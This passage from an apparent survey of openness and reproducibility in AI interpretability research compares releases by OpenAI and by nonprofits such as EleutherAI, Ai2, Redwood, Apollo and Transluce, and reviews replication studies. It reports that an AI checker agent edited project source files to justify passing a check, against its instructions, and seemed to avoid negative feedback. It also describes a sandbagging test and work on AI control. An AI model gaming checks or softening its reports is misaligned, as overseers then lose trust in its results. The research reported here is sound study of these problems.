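| Trained artefacts | Yes, a full suite | Features to browse, no SAE weights | None listed | Yes, pruned circuits |
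| Weights of the studied model | Yes | None | None | Yes for the sparse models |
| Model's training data | Not in the release | None | None | Not listed |
| Negative results | Worse scores with 512 active features | Large loss of predictive ability | Human-written data didn't fit the explanation | High cost and some unclear circuits |

### Accounts of unpublished research

The checklist covers only work that OpenAI has published. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes Calvin French-Owen, a former employee, who wrote of the company's safety work in July 2025 that "most of the work which is done isn't published". He thought OpenAI should do more to make it public. He was describing safety work in general, and his examples were hate speech, political bias, bioweapons, self-harm and attempts to manipulate models through their inputs. He didn't mention interpretability in this passage.

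The same forum post includes accounts from two anonymous former staff members. A policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get in the past few years, especially for papers that described a problem without a solution. A former technical employee said that the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems much more capable than people, had mostly been free to publish. The second account is more relevant to interpretability because that team's interpretability group produced the 2024 SAE paper, but OpenAI has since disbanded the team, so the account may be weak evidence of current practice.

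Two people spoke under their own names. Leo Gao, the lead author of both the SAE paper and the weight-sparse paper, said that OpenAI publishes most of its research relevant to existential risk, but that he is unusually willing to ignore pressure and colleagues might have a different experience. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said he had met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Both accounts could be true, since researchers on different projects may have been treated differently. Together they are decent evidence that some safety research stays inside OpenAI, but they don't show how much of it is interpretability.

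OpenAI has partly confirmed this. In its policy statement, *Our approach to alignment research*, it had promised to share alignment research "when it's safe to do so". It started an informal research blog in December 2025, and *Hello World* said the blog would carry work that otherwise wouldn't have been published. In *Announcing*, a member of the alignment team wrote that there had been more safety research at OpenAI than they expected, but much of it was too short or informal for the main company blog. Both December posts on persona features appeared on the new blog, so at least some of the unpublished work probably concerned interpretability.

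### Ordinary and commercial reasons

As at Anthropic, the effort of writing up small results may explain much of what OpenAI leaves unpublished. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that such harmless reasons probably account for most unpublished safety work, but it also lists commercial reasons and calls parts of its analysis speculative. Both kinds of reason often apply to the same research.

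| Unpublished work | Ordinary reason | Commercial reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way to make models more reliable | It seems too minor for a paper | It is a selling point, or a head start if regulation tightens |
| A finding that could also improve capabilities | Publishing it could speed up risky development | The lab wants the improvement for itself |
| A problem without a solution | Early results could cause a false alarm | It would be bad publicity |
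| A safety method that is expensive to use | Nobody had time to write it up | Critics would ask why the lab doesn't use it |

In each row, outsiders see only that there is no paper. Even the lab's own explanation may not reveal the reason, because a manager who wants to protect a commercial advantage can truthfully say that the research is also dual use (helpful for both safety and capabilities). The reported DeepMind embargo is easier to interpret because staff described rules that explicitly concerned strategic papers. Nobody in these accounts describes an equivalent written rule at OpenAI.

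The forum post cites a 2025 interview study by Sandhaus and colleagues in which people at self-driving car companies said their firms treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data. This makes the commercial explanation plausible for AI labs, though it isn't evidence about OpenAI.

Outsiders can make a better guess about why OpenAI withheld a tool than about why it withheld a paper, because they can compare releases. OpenAI released SAEs for GPT-2 but not for GPT-4, more likely to protect its commercial models from competitors or attackers than because it lacked time or feared spreading a dangerous technique. Uploading a finished SAE takes little work compared with training it, and OpenAI published the technique. Outsiders can't make a similar comparison for a study that OpenAI never announced. To find out why it stayed private, someone independent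 would have to see the unpublished work and the decisions about it, and the forum post suggests confidential audits for this purpose.

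## Nonprofits: EleutherAI, Ai2, Redwood Research, Apollo Research and Transluce

Nonprofits should find it easier than frontier labs to publish everything behind a result, because they usually have no flagship model to protect and no investors who expect a return. Even so, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default.

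EleutherAI and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) train language models and publish them with the training data. Redwood Research and Apollo Research have mostly contributed methods, and Transluce builds tools for inspecting models. EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers and became a nonprofit institute in early 2023. Ai2, Redwood and Transluce were nonprofits when they did the work described here and, as far as is known, still are. Apollo did its interpretability research under a fiscal sponsor, a nonprofit that provides a legal home for other people's projects. It became a company in January 2026.

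### Pythia and its training history

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models that EleutherAI had trained for research, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one model of each size on the Pile, its public text collection, and another on a copy with near-duplicate documents removed. Models trained on the same version received the same text in the same order.

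EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the weights) of each model over the course of training. One is the untrained network, ten are from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and the other 143 are 1,000 steps apart. The release also includes a script that rebuilds the exact batch of text used at each step. If a feature is missing at step 65,000 and present at step 66,000, a researcher can retrieve the roughly one million passages the model was trained on in between (1,024 per step).

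Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to use the supplied script for this, because a copy of the Pile would not be enough. The Pile contains about 334 billion tokens, but the models trained on about 300 billion, so the standard models may not have been trained on roughly a tenth of it.

They demonstrated the release with three studies that would be hard to do on other models. In the first, they found that whether a passage appeared early or late in training made no difference to how likely a model was to memorise it. In the second, after about 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, the larger models began to do better on questions whose key terms were common in the data. The smaller models mostly never developed this pattern. In the third, they repeated the last 7% or 21% of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on the benchmark they were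 targeting. An outsider would need the saved weights, the training code and the data to repeat this experiment.

These are studies of behaviour, but the checkpoints also let researchers watch internal structure develop. *Hidden Holes* (2024) used them to follow changes in the shape of a model's representations, layer by layer. *Position* (2026) argues that interpretability needs more work on training, because most circuit studies examine one model, often at one checkpoint. Someone who finds a circuit in the smallest GPT-2 usually doesn't know whether it exists in the next size up, or in the same model trained from a different random start. Studying a model's training can also overturn an interpretation. *Position* describes a case where selectivity inside a network seemed to help explain the network but turned out to be a remnant of early training.

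Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance in Pythia, using the same design for every model size even where they expected it to hurt the small models. To their surprise, the models did about as well as other open models of the same size in 2023, but the largest Pythia model is now far behind the frontier.

### EleutherAI's tools for other models

EleutherAI also makes tools for models it didn't train. Neuronpedia's *Llama3.1-8B* page lists an SAE with about 262,000 features that EleutherAI made for the Meta model in July 2024. The SAE's type, "Multi TopK", comes from OpenAI's 2024 work on SAEs.

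Few groups could label that many features by hand, since it would take about 4,400 hours at one minute each. EleutherAI's free library Delphi uses a language model to label each feature based on the texts that activate it, then tests the label by having a model predict which other texts will activate the feature. EleutherAI also has Sparsify, a library for training SAEs and transcoders, and Attribute, a library for attribution graphs. Together, the three libraries cover most of the steps from a downloaded model to a readable circuit.

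Published artefacts aren't always convenient for outsiders to use. According to Neuronpedia's *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B*, visitors can browse the features of EleutherAI's SAE on the site, but they can't run it on new text there unless someone asks the team to enable this. Otherwise, visitors would have to download the SAE and run it themselves.

### Olmo 3 and its data

Ai2, which GeekWire describes as a Seattle-based nonprofit, releases larger and better models than EleutherAI. According to Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), the institute publishes training data, code, methods, checkpoints, evaluations and documentation with its fully open models. Olmo 3, released in late 2025, is one of these models.

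The checkpoints matter because a short stage of training can change a model a lot. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in its first stage and about 0.1 trillion in its second.

| After stage | Tokens read so far | Maths score | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, general pretraining | 5.9 trillion | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| 2, midtraining | 6 trillion | 59.8 | 31.9 |
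| 3, training on long texts | 6.05 trillion | 54.4 | 30.6 |

The maths score more than doubled during less than 2% of the training, then lost some of that gain in the third stage. Outsiders couldn't tell when the improvement happened from the final weights alone. The checkpoints let them compare the model's internals before and after each stage, and the data lets them see the text it was trained on.

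Goodfire used this material to study preference training, a late stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Ai2 described the work in September 2026. Preference training had improved Olmo 3's general abilities but made it more willing to answer harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as part of a story. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in Dolci, Ai2's public preference dataset. In these, the preferred answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged it. Goodfire then tested changes to the data meant to fix this while keeping the other gains.

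The same method showed that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish, a change that researchers would probably not have thought to test for.

An outside company found a safety problem in Ai2's data because Ai2 had published every preferred and rejected answer. Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicising this work, but it isn't entirely flattering, since the faulty examples were Ai2's own.

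*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar method in more detail. The method groups the data by topic and measures how strongly the preference labels favour or penalise each concept within each topic. To filter out chance results, it repeats the measurement on two separate halves of the data and keeps a result only if both halves show an effect in the same direction. This filter is fairly weak by itself, because pure noise would pass it half the time, but the method also ranks results by size, which should move most of the noise down the list.

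Ai2's OLMoTrace highlights phrases in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and links to the sources. An exact match is useful for checking facts, but it doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) attempts the harder task of tracing an internal circuit to the training examples that produced it. Outsiders can't do this for a model whose training data is secret.

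### A circuit that appears in stages

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) is one of the clearest uses of Ai2's checkpoints. It examines the ability of OLMo 2, the generation before Olmo 3, to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The researchers tested six checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and five of the 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of 30 prompts. In one set, two labels each appeared twice. In the other, four labels each appeared once, so the model couldn't succeed by repeating a label it had already seen twice.

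The parts of the circuit appeared in a definite order:

1. Both models could copy a repeated label at the first checkpoint tested. In the smaller model, switching off 16 attention heads that detect repeated tokens removed this ability.
2. The smaller model then learned to withhold a label when none had been repeated. At the first three checkpoints it still gave one on 60% to 73% of those prompts, and at the last three on 3% to 17%. The change came between 315 billion and 839 billion tokens.
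3. Looking up the right label for a class came last. The 7-billion model could do this by 630 billion tokens, with 67% accuracy, and the smaller model never could.

Thirty prompts is a small sample, but a drop from about 20 prompts to about three is too large to be chance. The final weights alone would have shown which parts exist but not their order.

The researchers also tried Pythia-1.4B, but it performed at chance at all six checkpoints they tested, so they learned nothing from it about the order. The main drawback of relying on nonprofit models is that a completely open model can still be too weak to have the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

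Olmo 3 reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen 3. Olmo 3 scored 54.6 on maths and 30.9 on code, while Qwen 3 scored 67.2 and 46.2. Qwen 3 was trained on six times as much text, using almost seven times as much compute. Its weights are public but its training data are not, so researchers often have to choose between a better model and a better-documented one.

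Another advantage of small models is that individuals can afford to work with them. *Output Dilution* (2026) followed OLMoE, an Ai2 model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, through checkpoints from its first 20 billion tokens onwards. The experiments used PyTorch on Apple's graphics chips. The appendix lists the exact model versions and the command for each experiment, which should make them easy to reproduce.

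### Redwood Research: a circuit and a way to test it

Redwood's best-known interpretability result is a circuit in GPT-2 small for a task called indirect object identification. The model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang, Arthur Conmy, Alexandre Variengien and their co-authors traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to reduce attention to "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the end.

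To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it with an average value and measured whether the model still gave the right name. They also looked for backup heads that do a similar job, and reported gaps that remained in their explanation. OpenAI had already published GPT-2's weights, and the researchers published their code, so anyone with an ordinary computer could rerun the analysis. Many people have since re-tested this circuit.

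Redwood then tried to make such checks less dependent on each researcher's judgement. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues credit the work on GPT-2 as a strong inspiration. Researchers using their method must write an explanation as a diagram with three parts: the model's actual computation, a simpler computation it supposedly carries out, and a map that links the two. They then run an automated test designed to disprove the explanation.

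In the researchers' example, a model reads three numbers and outputs true or false. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results into "at least one of them is". The third number and part C supposedly don't matter. (One sentence in the document has D require both checks to succeed, which contradicts the description that follows.) The test works like this:

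1. Run the model on one input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Replace A's activations with those from another input whose first number is also above 3, such as (8, 0, 4). If the hypothesis is right, A represents the same thing both times.
3. Replace everything that the hypothesis calls irrelevant, such as part C, with activations from random inputs.
4. Make as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows, over many inputs, and compare the model's average performance with its normal performance.

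If the model gets much worse, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. Swapping in activations from real inputs has an advantage over setting activations to zero or adding noise, which can push the model into states it would never normally reach. A good score doesn't prove that the explanation is right. Chan and colleagues say the method can't rule out every false hypothesis, and they discuss counterexamples.

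They applied it to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance and to a two-layer language model, both tiny even by the standards of 2022. The write-up includes pseudocode, so readers can implement the method for their own models. It credits a colleague, Tao Lin, with writing the software for the experiments. However, the approach drew heavily on work by another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, that was still unpublished.

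Redwood later moved its main effort to AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Several people who had worked on these projects went to other organizations. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues listed Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill at Apollo, Adrià Garriga-Alonso at FAR AI and Arthur Conmy at Google DeepMind, where he later co-wrote the Gemma Scope 2 paper. These moves probably kept the ideas in use, but when a group changes direction, outsiders have to maintain its old code themselves or start again from the write-up.

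### Apollo Research: parameter decomposition

In January 2025, Apollo was one of the main centres of interpretability research outside the frontier labs. It led the review by Sharkey and colleagues and supplied six of its 29 authors. It had also trained SAEs to preserve the model's output, not just to reconstruct its activations. Neuronpedia still lists these SAEs.

That same month, Apollo researchers published parameter decomposition. An SAE splits up a model's activations, while parameter decomposition splits up its weights. If W is all of the model's weights, the method looks for components that add up to it:

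W ≈ P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The components are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary for any one input and each as simple as possible. If this works, each component is a mechanism that does one job, and researchers don't have to infer the mechanism from the activations it produces.

Apollo released the code for parameter decomposition, but the first version worked only on toy models, took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. Sharkey and others who had developed it then moved to Goodfire, where in mid-2025 they published a version that was more stable and needed less compute. The code for that version is in Goodfire's public repository, but a company with investors now decides how much of the later work to publish. Anyone who built on Apollo's original code would have to switch to the new version or maintain the old one.

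Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission and the same legal form as Anthropic. Apollo said that it would be hard to meet the growing demand for its safety research and tests as a nonprofit. The company raised money from investors, set up a separate team to sell monitoring tools for AI coding agents, and bought intellectual property from the nonprofit at a price based on an outside valuation. At least one board seat belongs to a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

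Apollo won't necessarily publish less after the change. It says it will expand its research, and philanthropy will continue to pay for some of it. But the announcement doesn't commit Apollo to publishing research or code, and it now has products whose methods competitors could copy. Interpretability also seems to be a smaller part of its work now. When Apollo advertised jobs in May 2026, it mentioned monitoring and the science of scheming (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), and its posts that September were about outside evaluations of frontier labs.

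### Transluce's promise of open tools

Transluce was founded on an argument for openness. In an October 2024 letter, its founders wrote that "companies building AI systems cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety", because safety can conflict with commercial priorities. They argued that outsiders therefore need tools that the public has been able to examine. They promised to release their technology as open source, test it first on open-weight models, where anyone could check the results, and then take it to frontier labs and governments.

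Transluce kept that promise with its first releases. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) included descriptions of every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and the weights of the model that wrote them. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated measures. Transluce also put the code online, including that for Monitor, an interface for finding and changing the neurons behind an answer.

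One reader of the founders' letter tried Monitor on a spelling question, and Llama answered that "berry" contained no r's. Among the active neurons, the reader found groups related to currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the reader suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. A single question can't establish that the association with rupees caused the mistake, but an outsider was able to form a hypothesis and test it without asking anyone for access.

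Transluce kept some of this focus in its later work. Its *Research* page lists a November 2025 study of circuits made of individual neurons and an August 2026 study of tools that read the activations of models with a trillion parameters. If outsiders can repeat the second study, the usual complaint that nonprofits study only small models will be less convincing. The page also lists ten evaluations and five investigations of incidents involving AI agents. These concern what models do, and readers can often check them without access to activations.

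Transluce has also tried publishing a plan before doing the work, which would help with the last item on the checklist, negative results. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes a large project in detail as "an experiment in public transparency" and promises regular updates. The project aims to build an AI model that can answer questions about another model. To make the answers checkable, the plan turns each question into a short program. One example tests for sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse than one can. The program runs 20 tasks with and without a note saying they are a safety test, and has another model score the answers out of 10. It flags the set if the scores are more than 1.5 points lower with the note. Anyone can rerun such a program or dispute the threshold. Because the plan is public, outsiders can also see if Transluce drops a stage without saying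 so, which is hard to notice at a lab that announces only finished work.

### The checklist for the five groups

The table uses one main release from each organisation.

| Item | EleutherAI: Pythia, 2023 | Ai2: Olmo 3, 2025 | Redwood: GPT-2 circuit, 2022 | Apollo: parameter decomposition, 2025 | Transluce: neuron descriptions, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write-up | Yes, peer reviewed | Yes | Yes, peer reviewed | Yes | Yes |
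| Full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code | Yes, for training and analysis | Yes, for training and evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trained artefacts | None in the original release | None in the original release | None needed | Small enough to retrain | Yes, descriptions and the model that wrote them |
| Weights of the studied model | Yes, 154 checkpoints per model | Yes, with checkpoints | Yes, from OpenAI | Toy models | Yes, from Meta |
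| Model's training data | Yes, in order | Yes | None | Generated for the experiments | None |
| Negative results | No clear benefit from removing duplicates | Lower scores after the third stage | Gaps in the explanation | High cost and sensitivity to settings | Unclear |

On these examples, the nonprofits publish more openly than the frontier labs. All five released code, whereas Anthropic released none with its main SAE study of Claude, and Google DeepMind apparently left the training code out of Gemma Scope 2. But Redwood and Transluce got their marks for model weights by using models that OpenAI and Meta had released, and DeepMind has released far more trained artefacts than any of the five.

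The nonprofits' most distinctive contribution is public training data. Of the labs' language model studies described so far, only Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model used a model trained on a public dataset, EleutherAI's Pile.

### What nonprofits can publish about closed models

A nonprofit that wants to study a frontier model needs the developer's permission, and the developer can attach conditions. The clearest public example is an agreement between Transluce and OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published in November 2026, Transluce staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December and assess OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour in its models.

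They will have access to several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), some of OpenAI's private tests, and many records of earlier training and test runs. Transluce says this is still much less than an OpenAI employee could see. The published terms don't mention weights or activations. The staff can use some of their own tools, but it isn't clear whether these will include tools for examining a model's internals.

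Transluce controls the text of its public report, but OpenAI will see it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. It may say publicly if the restrictions seriously affected its conclusions, and it plans to list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version.

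Money is a less direct influence. OpenAI will pay for the computing but not for the work. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* bars funders from editorial control and discloses that in 2025 Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees 6%. These were unrestricted personal donations, and the companies themselves gave nothing. A critic could still object that more than a third of Transluce's revenue came from employees of two companies it evaluates, though outsiders know this only because Transluce published the figures.

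METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a similar arrangement. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. In September 2026, Apollo argued that evaluators need the same access as the labs' employees, because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development.

The OpenAI agreement gives Transluce better access but less freedom to publish. Transluce can publish everything it finds in Llama, including descriptions of single neurons. If it finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI keeps internal, it can tell the board committee but can't publish the result.

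## Whether published results can be reproduced

Releasing a paper's code and data lets outsiders rerun the work, but it doesn't guarantee that they will get the same result. A file may be missing, or the code may do something slightly different from what the paper describes. A finding about Claude can also be correct even if nobody outside Anthropic can check it. The release checklist measures how easy a result is to test, not whether it holds up when tested. Only a few studies have tried to find out whether interpretability results do.

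### Rerunning the code

In the broadest attempt to check reproducibility, *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The agents received 30 pieces of interpretability research with their code and data. People had written only ten of these. Other AI agents had produced the remaining 20, ten of which tried to reproduce well-known results and ten of which addressed open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm.

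The system applied up to 23 yes-or-no checks to each project, such as whether the code ran and whether the conclusions followed from the results. A separate agent then repeated the experiment from the plan and the code, without seeing the original report, so that it couldn't copy the answer. The system also tried each finding on a new model or new examples. Bai and colleagues ran the whole process three times and marked a project as failing a check if it failed in any run. Three of the researchers did the same checks by hand, one person per project.

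Twenty-eight of the 30 projects failed at least one check on reproducibility. That sounds very bad, but the checks varied a lot in importance:

- 22 projects had a block of code that crashed.
- 20 had code that didn't correctly carry out the computation described.
- 19 repeated the same computation unnecessarily.
- 11 gave numbers more than 5% away from the original when the agent repeated the experiment.
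- 1 led to a different conclusion when the agent repeated it.

Crashes are often harmless because AI agents tend to fix an error in the next block. Repeated code is untidy, and the human reviewers usually disagreed with the system about it. The repeated experiments are more informative, since the numbers changed noticeably in about a third of the projects but the conclusion changed in only one.

In one project where the results didn't match, the original score was 0.66 and the new one was 0.72. The AI agent that did the original work had calculated its score on only the first 20 examples without saying so, while the checking agent used all of them. The new score was better, but the first report would still have misled readers about how the original score was calculated.

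The human-written projects had problems too. One paper on removing concepts from language models reported tests of how well the method resisted attacks, but the public code didn't include those tests. Another project contained a notebook file that wouldn't open. Both projects would get a "yes" for code on the release checklist.

Bai and colleagues report that the system found 67 of the 87 problems that the human reviewers found, plus 51 that the reviewers missed. The 51 may be wrong, because the paper's averages per project, multiplied by 30, imply that the system found 137 problems and that the reviewers found 69 of those, so they would have missed 68. On either count, the system found many problems that the reviewers missed, mostly in parts of the work that take a long time to check. The reviewers took an average of 3.35 hours for each human-written project, and the system took about one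 hour.

The study also suggests that an AI reviewer needs the code to judge whether results can be reproduced. With full access, the system agreed with the human reviewers on 81% of the reproducibility checks. When it could read only the written report, agreement fell to 26%, largely because it failed too many projects. It still judged whether a report was coherent almost as well as it had with full access.

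These results can't be split by lab, nonprofit or university. Bai and colleagues compare types of task and never mention affiliation. They don't explain how they chose the ten human-written projects, and David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability group, co-wrote seven of them. All ten had public code, so the study can't show how reproducible papers without code are.

The checker itself may be unreliable. In early runs it sometimes edited a project's source files to justify a pass, against its instructions, and the researchers had to restrict its access. They also noticed that it seemed to avoid giving negative feedback.

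### One circuit with many scores

A rerun can match the original number exactly and still mislead people if that number depends on an arbitrary choice. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed this by re-implementing several earlier circuit studies. Its main example was Redwood Research's GPT-2 circuit, which completes a sentence about Mary and John with the right name.

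Redwood tested it by switching off the rest of the model, which researchers call ablation. The usual score for such a test is called faithfulness. If the logit of a name is the model's raw score for it, and the gap is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, then

faithfulness = (gap with only the circuit working) / (gap in the full model) × 100%

A score of 100% means the circuit favours the right name exactly as strongly as the full model does. Scores far above 100% are also a bad sign, since the circuit is then doing something the full model doesn't. The original study reported 87%.

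Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation, and found that the seven earlier studies they compared had all made them differently. For the GPT-2 circuit, these choices mattered:

1. Researchers can switch off whole components or only the connections between them. Switching off connections gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to what the original researchers claimed about the circuit.
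2. They can replace a component's output with its average over many prompts or with its output on one other prompt. The second option gave lower scores.
3. They can do this at every word or only at the positions that the circuit specifies. Doing it at every word gave lower scores.

Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. The original study averaged the gaps across prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged those. For example, if the full model has gaps of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts and the circuit has gaps of 3 and 1, the first method gives (3 + 1) / (4 + 0.5), or 89%. The second gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Scores also varied enormously between prompts. A few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's gap is close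 to zero.

Miller and colleagues think that some of these choices have no correct method for everyone to adopt, because the ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. If researchers replace everything outside the circuit with averages over similar prompts, they keep whatever those prompts have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. The circuit then only has to choose the right name. If they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit also has to work out that the next word should be a name. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but they may have different circuits.

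Mismatched ablation methods have made automatic circuit-finding tools look less accurate than they were. In one test on a tiny model whose algorithm researchers knew in advance, three tools seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. The researchers had defined that circuit with one kind of ablation, and the tools used another. When Miller and colleagues made the two match, all three tools found the circuit perfectly.

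*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked at worst cases instead of the average, searching for inputs on which a circuit's output differed most from the full model's. The GPT-2 name circuit and a circuit for completing Python documentation both failed to match the full model even on ordinary examples of their own tasks. This is a more serious criticism than a changeable score, because a circuit that explains the average prompt may still be wrong about many individual ones.

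Other people could find the original work's weaknesses because it was unusually open, and those weaknesses don't make it look careless. Anthropic's experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku involved similar choices, such as how strongly to suppress a feature and up to which layer, but outsiders can't vary these choices to see whether the results change.

Replications are also rarer than they should be. A researcher who worked on the 2024 re-implementation later said that rebuilding other people's experiments takes a lot of time and brings little reward, and that they had done it mostly because they were already writing a software library. They suspected that many AI safety papers contain important bugs that nobody notices.

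### Papers that contradict each other

Sometimes two studies both seem sound but disagree. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes a case from research on how small networks learn group operations, a type of abstract algebra. Chughtai et al. (2023) and Stander et al. (2024) proposed conflicting explanations of the same mechanism, and both papers passed peer review. Wu et al. (2025) found that each was partly right, but that differences in their methods had made the results impossible to compare.

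More openness might have shortened the argument but couldn't have prevented it, because the disagreement was about what the experiments meant. Somebody had to do new work to connect the two explanations. The networks were also very small, which made them much easier to analyse completely than a commercial language model. If two teams disagreed about a mechanism in Claude and one of them was outside Anthropic, a third team would have no obvious way to settle it.

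Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published papers, and gradually turn them into shared guidelines. Much of this material already exists, but it is scattered across forum comments, social media threads and private messages. The proposal is sensible, but the paper does not test it. They acknowledge that the platform depends on people taking part, and the lack of reward for replication would discourage participation there too.

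### Sparse autoencoders outside Anthropic

Outsiders have replicated findings about sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more often than any other findings about closed models. In October 2023, the month "Towards Monosemanticity" appeared, Neel Nanda trained SAEs on a one-layer model of his own and released the code and weights. Since then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, EleutherAI and Goodfire have released SAEs for open models. The general claim that SAEs find many readable features is therefore about as well replicated as any in the field, although DeepMind's negative results cast doubt on how useful those features are.

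One developer also built a complete set of tools for Llama 3.2 3B as a personal project, from recording activations to labelling the features, and put the code, data and trained SAEs online. A reader later asked why the project had been taken down. A release is of little use if it disappears, and personal projects are probably more likely to disappear than those an institution maintains.

### Introspection in Qwen and Llama

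Later replications have taken on more surprising claims. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, reported that Claude can sometimes notice when researchers interfere with its activations. To test this, researchers record a model's activations on prompts about a concept such as bread, then subtract its activations on neutral prompts. This gives a direction v for the concept. They then add it to the model's activations h while the model is running:

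h′ = h + α·v

where α sets the strength. They tell the model that they may have injected a "thought", and ask whether it detects one and what it is about. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used the 50 concepts from the Claude study and 771 more, and built on code from an earlier open project by Parikh. They ran 61,575 trials on Qwen alone, with different layers and strengths.

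The basic result replicated. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, and Llama in 4% to 32%. The models named the right concept less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama. Lindsey counted a success only if Claude also named the concept, so these lower figures are the fairer comparison with Claude's 20%. Neither model gave a false alarm, but the researchers ran only 30 trials without an injection for Qwen and 50 for Llama. Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

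Lederman and Mahowald then added controls that make the result harder to interpret. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received an injected thought as when asked about itself. Even at a layer where it passed this control, it answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this, so there still seems to be a real effect at some layers, but part of what looks like introspection is a tendency to say yes to strange questions.

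When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, the answer was "apple" 75% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. They attribute the right answers to the injection itself, because adding a "bread" direction makes a model more likely to talk about bread. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it named the right concept much less often.

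This doesn't show that the same thing happens in Claude. If it does, naming the concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it first appears. Anthropic could find out by running these controls on Claude.

### Emotions in Gemma and Apertus

In April 2026 Anthropic published a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. The researchers had Claude write 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's activations for each emotion. The averages differed most along a dimension that lined up with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and second most along one that lined up with arousal, or how intense it is. Psychologists have long used the same two dimensions to describe human emotions.

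*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated this part of the study on Google's Gemma 2 27B. Anthropic had published the list of emotions, the topics and the story prompt, but not the stories, so Hollowell had the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 205,200 new ones. This will be possible only while Anthropic offers that model. Anthropic said it used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude but didn't say how many layers Claude has, so Hollowell chose layer 31 of Gemma's 46.

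van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tried two smaller models, Gemma-4-E4B and the fully open Apertus-8B. They had each model write its own stories, only nine per emotion, and tested both models on both sets. Anthropic had not released its code, so they rebuilt the method from the paper.

The table gives the correlation between each model's two main dimensions and human ratings of the emotion words. A value of 1 would be a perfect match.

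| Model tested | Who wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
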